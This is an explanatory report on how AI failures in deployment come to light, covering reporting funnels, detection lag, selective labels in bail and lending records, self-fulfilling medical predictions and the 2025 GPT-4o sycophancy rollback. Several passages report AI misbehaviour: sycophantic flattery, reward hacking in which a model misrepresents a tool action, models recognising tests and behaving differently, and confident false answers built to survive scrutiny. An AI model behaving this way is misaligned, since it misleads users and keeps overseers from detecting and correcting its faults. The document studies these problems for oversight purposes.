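# Which deployment settings generate feedback that reveals when an AI system misbehaves

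## What must happen before an AI failure in use is noticed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many decisions about people. Police use them to match faces, lenders to score borrowers, hospitals to write up appointments, online platforms to decide which posts to remove, and benefit agencies to search for fraud. Members of the public also ask chatbots for advice. These systems regularly fail, and someone has to learn of a failure before it can be corrected. The ways people learn of failures, known as feedback channels, differ a great deal in speed and in how much information they provide.

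An AI failure may take days or years to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users to a dangerous degree, even encouraging them to stop taking medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how users posted enough examples of the same fault online that OpenAI noticed, and the company withdrew the update after about a week. Michigan's fraud-detection algorithm MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people who had claimed unemployment benefits. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

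### Misbehaviour, malfunction and misalignment

An AI system misbehaves when, in deployment, it acts against what its users, its operator or the law intended, whatever the cause. This includes ordinary malfunctions, such as a coding error or an out-of-date database. Misalignment is the narrower case in which the system misbehaves because it pursues something other than what people intended, so the misbehaviour recurs from case to case.

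Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) draw the line a little differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, though they stretch "knowingly" to include a bias instilled by training. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, they call that a mistake. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, even though it has information that they are false. The misalignment in these examples is much harder to detect than the mistake, because people notice a power cut but have no reason to complain about an answer that survives their scrutiny.

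Many of the best-known failures in courts, banks and hospitals fall between these. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they have the system predict or optimise a proxy, a measurable substitute. A system with a bad proxy errs systematically, much as a misaligned one would, but people chose the wrong target for it, and it does not change its behaviour when someone checks it. Raji and colleagues sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appeared after deployment, and false or inflated claims by vendors. They had no category for systems with aims of their own, a worry they considered very premature.

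That judgement is now dated for chatbots and AI agents. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator in ordinary ChatGPT traffic while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. The sector cases, however, still mostly involve bad proxies and bad design. They are good evidence of how feedback channels work, including who noticed a failure and how long it took. They are much weaker evidence about a goal-directed system that had something to gain from concealment, which would probably take longer to find.

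### The chain from failure to correction

Six things have to happen before anyone corrects a failing system:

1. The failure has an effect.
2. Someone sees the effect.
3. That person recognises it as wrong.
4. The person attributes it to the AI system, and not to a human being, a rule or chance.
5. The person reports it where the report counts.
6. Someone puts the reports together and acts on them.

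*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for the public databases that collect AI failures.

Any step between an AI system's error and someone noticing it can fail. A wrong risk score has no effect if no judge reads it. A lender sees whether the borrowers it accepts repay their loans, but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the problem of selective labels).

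People fail to recognise AI misbehaviour more often than one might expect. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. The chatbot named a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected. The user could object only because they had felt the earthquake, and someone asking from another continent would probably have believed the answer. Some of the misbehaviour Sheahan's method found appeared to be imperceptible to the users.

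Attribution, the tracing of a harm to the system, can fail even when everybody sees the harm. The British Post Office's Horizon software, an accounting system and not AI in today's sense, is an extreme example. From 1999 it produced false discrepancies in the accounts of local branches. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts how auditors treated its output as the truth, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. A 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, describes an AI scribe, a tool that turns the talk in a medical appointment into notes, that put a false claim of illegal drug use into an Australian patient's record. The clinic had asked the patient to consent to the AI transcription, but a patient who didn't know about the scribe would have had good reason to blame the doctor.

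Reports of a failure also have to be combined with similar reports. Dai and colleagues point out that one person's bad experience does not by itself show a problem with the system, but many similar ones might. In the GPT-4o case, social media brought the reports together because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Social media does not do this for a dull fault that affects a small group, which is the argument for reporting systems that deliberately pool complaints.

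### Coverage

Coverage is the share of all failures that a channel brings to light. It equals the product of the probabilities at each step, where each probability applies only to the failures that got through the step before:

coverage = P(effect) × P(seen, given an effect) × P(recognised, given seen) × P(attributed, given recognised) × P(reported, given attributed) × P(pooled and acted on, given reported)

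If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, coverage is about 26%. If one step's success rate drops to 1%, coverage falls to about 0.3%, and perfecting the other five would raise it only to 1%. A complaints hotline therefore does little for people who cannot tell that an AI system harmed them.

Epidemiologists have multiplied probabilities like these for years. A case of food poisoning enters the US count only if the patient sees a doctor and gives a sample, and the laboratory then tests for the right germ and finds it. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about 39 *Salmonella* illnesses for every confirmed one, and about 53 for *Campylobacter*, so only roughly 2 to 3% are confirmed. For invasive listeriosis, which puts most patients in hospital, the ratio is 1.7, so nearly 60% are confirmed. These estimates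 rely on a separate survey that asks the general population about stomach illness, including people who never saw a doctor, because case reports alone don't show how many cases they miss. AI failures mostly have no comparable survey.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged US users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations. The AI Incident Database held 12 matching entries for that year. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. A few of the database entries also represent thousands of conversations each. News reports rarely cover conversations that led to no injury. Even with generous allowances, the public record included at most a few per cent of these failures.

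Some failures are also more likely to be recorded than others, so the record is a distorted sample as well as a small one. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot answer in English to get through the funnel easily. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Its owner eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

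### Detection lag

Detection lag is the time from the first failure to the point at which someone able to act knows of the pattern. It depends on how often people report failures and how many of their complaints are justified. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. If people complain about 1% of the wrong decisions, one justified complaint arrives each day. If they also complain about 0.05% of the 9,900 correct decisions, because people dislike bad news even when it is accurate, about five unjustified complaints arrive each day as well. Although a wrong decision is 20 times as likely as a correct one to draw a complaint, only about one complaint in six is justified.

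How long the pattern takes to emerge depends on whether the complaints office investigates complaints or only counts them. If it investigates every complaint and can identify the true ones, it waits for enough true reports to convince it, say 20. The wait in days is 20 ÷ (volume × error rate × reporting rate). If the office only counts complaints, it waits until the total clearly exceeds what the usual five a day would produce. If complaints arrive independently and the office requires an excess of three standard deviations, that wait in days is 9 × (usual daily complaints) ÷ (extra daily complaints)². Each row after the first changes one number.

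| Invented case | True reports a day | False reports a day | Days to 20 true reports | Days until the total stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 decisions a day, 1% wrong, 1% of those reported | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Volume falls to 1,000 a day | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 500 |
| Error rate falls to 0.1% | 0.1 | 5 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Reporting rate falls to 0.1% | 0.1 | 5 | 200 | 18,000 |

If volume falls tenfold, either wait becomes ten times longer. If the error rate falls tenfold, the wait for the office that only counts complaints grows a hundredfold, to nearly 14 years, because false complaints keep coming at the old rate. By then the system has made about 50,000 wrong decisions, against 5,000 in the original case, so the rarer fault does more damage before anyone notices it. If the reporting rate falls so that a wrong decision is only twice as likely as a correct one to draw a complaint,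 the wait reaches 49 years. Any delay before the harm becomes visible adds to these waits.

### Who notices

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how providers monitor their own systems with several layers of automated detection, looking for anomalies and for measurements that cross a threshold. Those monitors catch only what somebody thought to measure. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks to months later. That is a small sample from a single researcher, but a larger study points the same way. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) coded 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had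 found the rest. The true share of internal detection must be higher, because a company that quietly fixes a fault seldom makes the news.

Outsiders' news reaches someone able to act through four main channels.

In markets, customers give feedback by complaining or by taking their business elsewhere. The firm that sells or runs the system listens because it wants their money. This channel serves people who pay, but a person whom the system only scores often has no business to take away.

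People harmed by a system that a public agency runs can write to a representative, talk to the press and eventually vote, and officeholders listen because they want to be re-elected. How much attention a fault gets can then depend as much on how many people it affects, and whether other voters sympathise with them, as on how bad it is.

Through legal channels, one person's complaint can be enough to get an AI failure noticed. Someone with a grievance can appeal, sue or go to a regulator, and the law requires whoever receives the complaint to respond, even in a small case. In some fields, operators must also report failures themselves. When Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable on his complaint alone. But a ruling for one person may not reveal how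 many others got the same answer.

Professionals such as doctors and lawyers see a tool's output as they work, and they have the training to recognise an error that a customer would miss. They report errors to colleagues, employers, vendors or a professional body. Liability and the risk of losing a licence give both the professionals and those they tell a reason to act. The main weakness of this feedback is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

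### Why testing before release is not enough

Tests find many AI failures before anyone gets hurt, but most of these tests take place in controlled environments that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. Tests also cover far fewer requests than real use, so they can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of showing up in a test of 10,000, but will occur about a thousand times in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast from small tests what will happen over up to a thousand times more queries, but it covers only behaviours that the tester already has in mind.

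Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's researchers tried to get round this by replaying real conversations from an earlier model's users and letting the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of these replays as tests, the same rate as for real traffic, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forecasts usually came close to the rates later measured in use. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the calculator trick, which was predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured at 35.2. OpenAI adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also depends on earlier deployment, because the conversations come from a previous model's users.

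New kinds of systems have no such history to replay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use exposed new types of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

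## Why can a system's own records hide its errors?

The easiest way to check an AI system in use is to compare its past predictions with what happened next. Courts, banks and hospitals keep records that seem to allow this, but a prediction often changes the outcome, or whether anyone learns of it. A bad system's records can therefore look as good as a good one's, and its operator may monitor them for years without seeing the errors.

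### Missing outcomes

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people and refuses 300 of them. Of the 700 it accepts, 70 turn out badly: they default on a loan, say, or fail to appear in court. The records then hold 630 good outcomes, 70 bad ones and 300 blanks, because nobody learns how a refused person would have turned out. Those records fit two very different tools:

| | If 30 of the refused would have turned out badly | If 270 would have |
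|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes on record | 70 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| People refused needlessly | 270 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 660 (66%) | 900 (90%) |
| Share of all bad risks that the tool refused | 30% | 79% |

If 30 of the refused are bad risks, their rate is 10%, the same as among the accepted, so the operator could have done as well by choosing at random. If 270 are, the rate is 90% and the tool works very well. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies how to evaluate predictions when past decisions have hidden some of the outcomes in this way.

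Without further assumptions, from 0 to 300 of the people refused might have turned out badly, so between 63% and 93% of the tool's decisions were correct. Screening another million people in the same way would not narrow that range. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning the data limit the answer to a range but do not determine a single value.

The records also show everyone the tool wrongly accepted but no one it wrongly refused. Making the tool stricter therefore usually lowers the recorded failure rate, no matter how many more people it refuses needlessly.

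A new model trained on the same records has the same problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates the likelihood of a bad outcome for people whom someone had already decided to accept, rather than for people in general. For some groups, the records contain no accepted cases. New Hampshire, for example, may deny release before trial to people arrested for murder, so a model can only extrapolate from other defendants.

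De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They altered the data so that the workers' confident decisions not to investigate were always correct. A model trained only on the investigated cases did badly on the full set, but the problem did not show up when they tested it on the investigated cases alone.

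### What bail records can and cannot recover

When a US judge denies bail, the defendant waits for trial in jail and is brought to court. The record then shows a good outcome that the detention produced, which is more misleading than a missing outcome. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. Only 0.01% of defendants who had been denied bail failed to appear, mostly because of events such as escape or death. Someone who took this figure at face value would conclude that the defendants judges considered riskiest were the most reliable.

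Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling such cases. One kept the recorded outcomes, another assumed that every detained defendant would have absconded, and a third dropped the detained defendants. The other two reweighted the released defendants to represent the detained ones, or filled in each missing outcome from similar released defendants. Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can verify, and the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Yet on the cases with known outcomes, every combination of method and model scored between 9.8 and 11.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so those cases give little reason to prefer one method over another.

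Estimating missing outcomes from similar people can fail when the judge knew something relevant that isn't in the file. Imagine 100 defendants with identical files. In person, 50 seem reliable and 50 seem unreliable. If released, 10% of the first group and 40% of the second would miss court. The judge releases 40 of the reliable-looking defendants and 10 of the unreliable-looking ones, and 8 of these 50 miss court. An analyst who has only the files would estimate that 8 of the 50 detained defendants would also have missed court, but the true number is 17. The files and outcomes would look the same if the judge's impressions were worthless and every defendant had a 16% risk, so the analyst cannot tell whether the judge is perceptive or prejudiced.

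Real files also omit this kind of information. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) had 64 facts about each of 165,055 cases, but not the defendant's demeanour. They found that under certain conditions an analyst can still rank defendants by risk fairly accurately without knowing how high anyone's risk is. Such a ranking may be enough to choose whom to release, but not to determine how many people a court detains needlessly.

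Comparing judges reveals more about the missing outcomes. Suppose the 1,000 people above are defendants, the court assigns cases at random, and a strict judge detained 300 of them and released 700, of whom 70 failed to appear. A lenient judge with another 1,000 defendants released 900, of whom 140 failed to appear. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 140 and 240 would have failed to appear. Because cases were assigned at random, about the same range applies to the strict judge's defendants. So between 70 and 170 of the 300 people the strict judge detained would have failed to appear, and at least 130 would have turned up. This rules out both columns of the table.

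Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same differences to compare an algorithm with a judge, in a method they call contraction. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, removes the 200 that the algorithm rates riskiest, and counts the failures among the remaining 700. If fewer than 70 of them failed, the algorithm does better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This works even when judges act on information missing from the files, but it cannot estimate what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does.

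Information that only the judge has may also improve decisions less than judges think. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is a quasi-experimental study of judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. In the setting it examined, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

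Where decision-makers don't vary, analysts can state an assumption and calculate what follows from it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how far refused people may differ from accepted people with the same file. In the invented case, 10% of accepted people turned out badly. Suppose the rate among the refused would have been 0 to 20 percentage points higher. Then 30 to 90 of them would have been bad risks, and between 66% and 72% of decisions were correct. The analyst can also calculate how large the hidden difference must be before a conclusion fails, which the paper calls the breakdown level. The conclusion that most refusals were needless holds until the difference reaches 40 points. Judging whether a difference that large is plausible requires knowledge of the courts or banks that the records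 don't contain.

Newer work has not removed this limit. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, get a single answer only if outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded attributes. Without that assumption, they can still sometimes show that a tool could be improved, by constructing an alternative that, on certain measures of accuracy and fairness, is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They also warn that the accuracy figures the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems could be too high if operators calculate them only from observed outcomes.

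### Self-fulfilling predictions

Records that include every outcome can still mislead if the predictions caused those outcomes. Suppose a hospital gives a treatment to all its patients with a certain disease. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 80 survive, and of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival chances of 80% and 40%. The treatment is scarce, so the hospital reserves it for patients with a predicted chance above 50%. Without it, only 10 of the next 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive.

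When the hospital now checks the model, its measured performance has improved, even though thirty more patients have died. If a prediction above 50% counts as a forecast of survival, the model was correct for 140 of 200 patients before the change (70%) and 170 afterwards (85%). The AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates two outcomes, rises from 0.71 to 0.85. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half.

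Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. Their result assumes the following:

- Doctors either give a treatment or withhold it, the outcome either happens or doesn't, and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature of the patient.
- Before the model arrived, doctors treated everybody or nobody.
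- Doctors now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and this separates patients with the feature from those without it.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group's outcomes are completely certain.

If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment does not reduce the chance of it in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however accurate the model was at the start. The new policy does harm whenever it takes the treatment from a group that was benefiting from it. For example, a hospital that used to treat everyone and now withholds an effective treatment from patients with a poor prognosis harms those patients, but the AUC does not fall.

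The same rise in AUC would be good news if the hospital had previously treated nobody, because patients with a good prognosis would now be doing even better. A fall in AUC can also be good news. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the model's predictions look worse. An operator who judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping patients.

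In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some of them AUC rose by more than 0.1. The proof does not cover models with many features, or hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others, as most real hospitals do. It also does not show how common the problem is. But doctors do follow the policy it describes when they use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

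The one trace of the error in the records is that the model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer match the observed rates. It gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 10% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration shows that the model had an effect, but not whether the effect was good or bad. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The new version would predict 10%, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the predictions would match the outcomes again.

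When a model's predictions determine who receives a treatment, later improvements in that treatment may go unnoticed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receives it.

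A prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient then dies, the record looks the same whether or not treatment would have saved them.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

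Records can also mislead an operator who measures the wrong thing, even if every outcome is recorded and the predictions don't influence the outcomes. The best-known case is a health-risk score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

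For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that a large academic hospital had used from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers linked each score to the patient's bills and also to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

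The score was fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. Among the 5% of patients it rated riskiest, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill they were. When the researchers simulated a score without the gap in illness, the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

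More accurate cost predictions would not have helped. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on how health researchers choose their measures, argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, and that the model would have passed too. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

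Outside academics found the fault because they had the score's inputs, its output, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' health records, a combination that independent researchers rarely get. Their study appeared nearly four years after the last of the scores it examined, so the public did not know about the fault for at least that long. The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients, a check it could have run all along, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

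Little can be inferred about products sold in 2026 from the score's design in 2019. Researchers now know to look for the problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which contains the 2024 STANDING Together recommendations, advises people who document health data to highlight labels at high risk of bias, including proxies such as cost used as a stand-in for need. Buyers can use this documentation to see where to look, but somebody must still collect or link a second measure to find out how far a proxy departs from what people want.

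### A test for hidden errors

You can find out whether a particular kind of error leaves a trace by taking one case and asking whether the record would look different if the decision had been right.

| Error | What the record contains | Would a correct decision look different? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool accepts someone who turns out badly | The bad outcome | Yes |
| The tool refuses someone who would have turned out well | A blank, or for bail an appearance in court that detention guaranteed | No |
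| A warning system misses an illness that doctors later diagnose | The diagnosis, without an earlier warning | Yes |
| A model predicts death, and doctors withhold a treatment that would have worked | A death, as predicted | No |
| A cost score ranks a very ill patient low because that patient receives little care | A low cost, as predicted | Not in the bills, but it would in the diagnoses |

Errors that pass this test can still go unnoticed if nobody looks, but an outsider with the records can find them. Outside researchers did this with a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The outside researchers could count the missed cases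 because patients developed sepsis, and doctors diagnosed it, whether or not the system had raised an alert.

If the answer is no, the operator needs either outcomes the system did not control or a different set of records, because examining the same records more carefully won't help. Getting such outcomes may mean accepting a few people the system would have refused. For the cost score, the diagnoses that exposed the fault were already in the hospital's files.

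## When do customers and markets expose a failure?

Customers can alert a company to a faulty product by leaving (exit) or by complaining (voice), a distinction the economist Albert Hirschman drew in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A company that loses customers knows that something is wrong but not what. A complaint usually identifies the fault, but complaining takes effort, and people who can easily switch to a rival have less reason to bother. Hirschman also worried that the customers who cared most about quality would leave first, and the company would lose its best critics.

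Customer departures don't reveal a fault that every rival shares. Suppose three chatbot companies have 10 million subscribers each, and all three chatbots give the same kind of bad advice. Every month, 300,000 disappointed subscribers leave each company and split evenly between the other two. Each company gains as many subscribers as it loses, so its total stays at 10 million.

### What customers can judge

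Customers complain or leave only if they can tell that a product is bad. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

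How easily users can judge a chatbot depends on what they use it for. They can judge its speed and manner in a few minutes of free use. If it writes code, they can run the code and see whether it crashes. But a user who asks about a rash or a contract clause may never learn whether the answer was right. Competition will therefore probably improve a chatbot's manner and code sooner than its legal advice.

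A market exposes a failure reliably only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What happens without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears the harm | The person who pays has no reason to complain | A landlord buys a score that wrongly rejects good tenants |
| The buyer sees the harm soon | The company goes on selling the product in the meantime | A chatbot recommends saving too little for a pension |
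| The buyer can trace the harm to the product | The buyer blames something else | A shopkeeper blames a quiet season for losses caused by a pricing tool |
| The buyer can leave | The company can ignore complaints at little cost | A hospital would need years to replace its records system |

### The GPT-4o episode

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 met all four conditions. Its fault was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained such updates by having the model answer prompts, scoring the answers with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measured, among other things, whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users.

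The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in most of the checks before release, including OpenAI's prepared test questions. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave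 more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users posted examples online, including some in which ChatGPT endorsed the belief that the earth is flat. Some people deliberately tested the model with prompts likely to provoke the fault, as Dai and colleagues describe in their paper on pooled user reports. AI experts and former executives joined in, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

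By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. By OpenAI's dates, the rollback began four days after the release began. Dai and colleagues date the update slightly earlier and count about a week. Complaints must have been the main reason for the rollback, because subscribers pay by the month and few could have cancelled in time to influence the decision.

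OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on 30 April. In a longer account, it said that its A/B tests had lacked the right measures and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the ratings looked good. It also admitted that it had not prioritised people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown over the previous year.

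GPT-4o's sycophancy was unusually easy to complain about. It appeared suddenly, so users could compare the new answers with those from the week before. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the model had a single default personality. Anyone who read a complaint could therefore type in a silly idea and check within a minute whether ChatGPT praised it. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could easily act on the complaints.

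A fault that affected only a few users would probably have lasted much longer. A hypothetical chatbot with 10 million subscribers loses 400,000 of them in a normal month, give or take 20,000. If a fault affects everyone and drives away one subscriber in 50, the company loses an extra 200,000 and is sure to notice. If a fault affects only 10,000 people, perhaps those with a particular mental illness, and drives away half of them, the company loses an extra 5,000, which is well within normal variation.

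An A/B test wouldn't reveal the rarer fault either. The fault would affect about ten of 10,000 users in the test. If the other 9,990 liked the new version even slightly better, the average rating would probably rise.

### When customers prefer the fault

The users in OpenAI's A/B test may well have given their honest opinion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US on how flattery affects users and whether they like it. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where members of an online forum had judged them in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong.

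In the other experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already described this experiment in a preprint of the same title. The table gives the average effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one.

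| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants were also about 13% more willing to use the flattering chatbot again, both in the live experiment and in the imagined-quarrel experiment with 804 participants. In the other imagined-quarrel experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more, but flattery changed people's judgement of the quarrel just as much when they believed the reply came from an AI system.

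These experiments probably overstate how much people like flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of them, and some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured people's intentions after only one session, and someone who used a more candid chatbot for months might come to prefer it.

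The results are compatible with the outcry of April 2025. People object to flattery when they recognise it, and ChatGPT's praise for absurd ideas was easy to recognise. Flattery about one's own quarrel is harder to spot. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", though the other person in the quarrel, who wasn't the customer, might have disagreed.

Dissatisfied users also had few alternatives. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 posts from a forum that had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The paper concludes that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right for any company that trains its models on users' immediate ratings, because satisfied users' ratings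 then reinforce the fault.

### A slow change in how people used ChatGPT

People are also less likely to complain about a gradual change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracked how common different topics were in 137,154 posts from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Software grouped the posts into topics without a predefined list.

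Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

The researchers then worked out how soon someone could have spotted the change using only the posts available at the time. Their method checks each day's new posts for evidence that a topic has grown by more than 5% over its past average. It keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring runs. For posts about therapy, it would have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, less than six months after GPT-4o came out and about six months before the sycophantic update.

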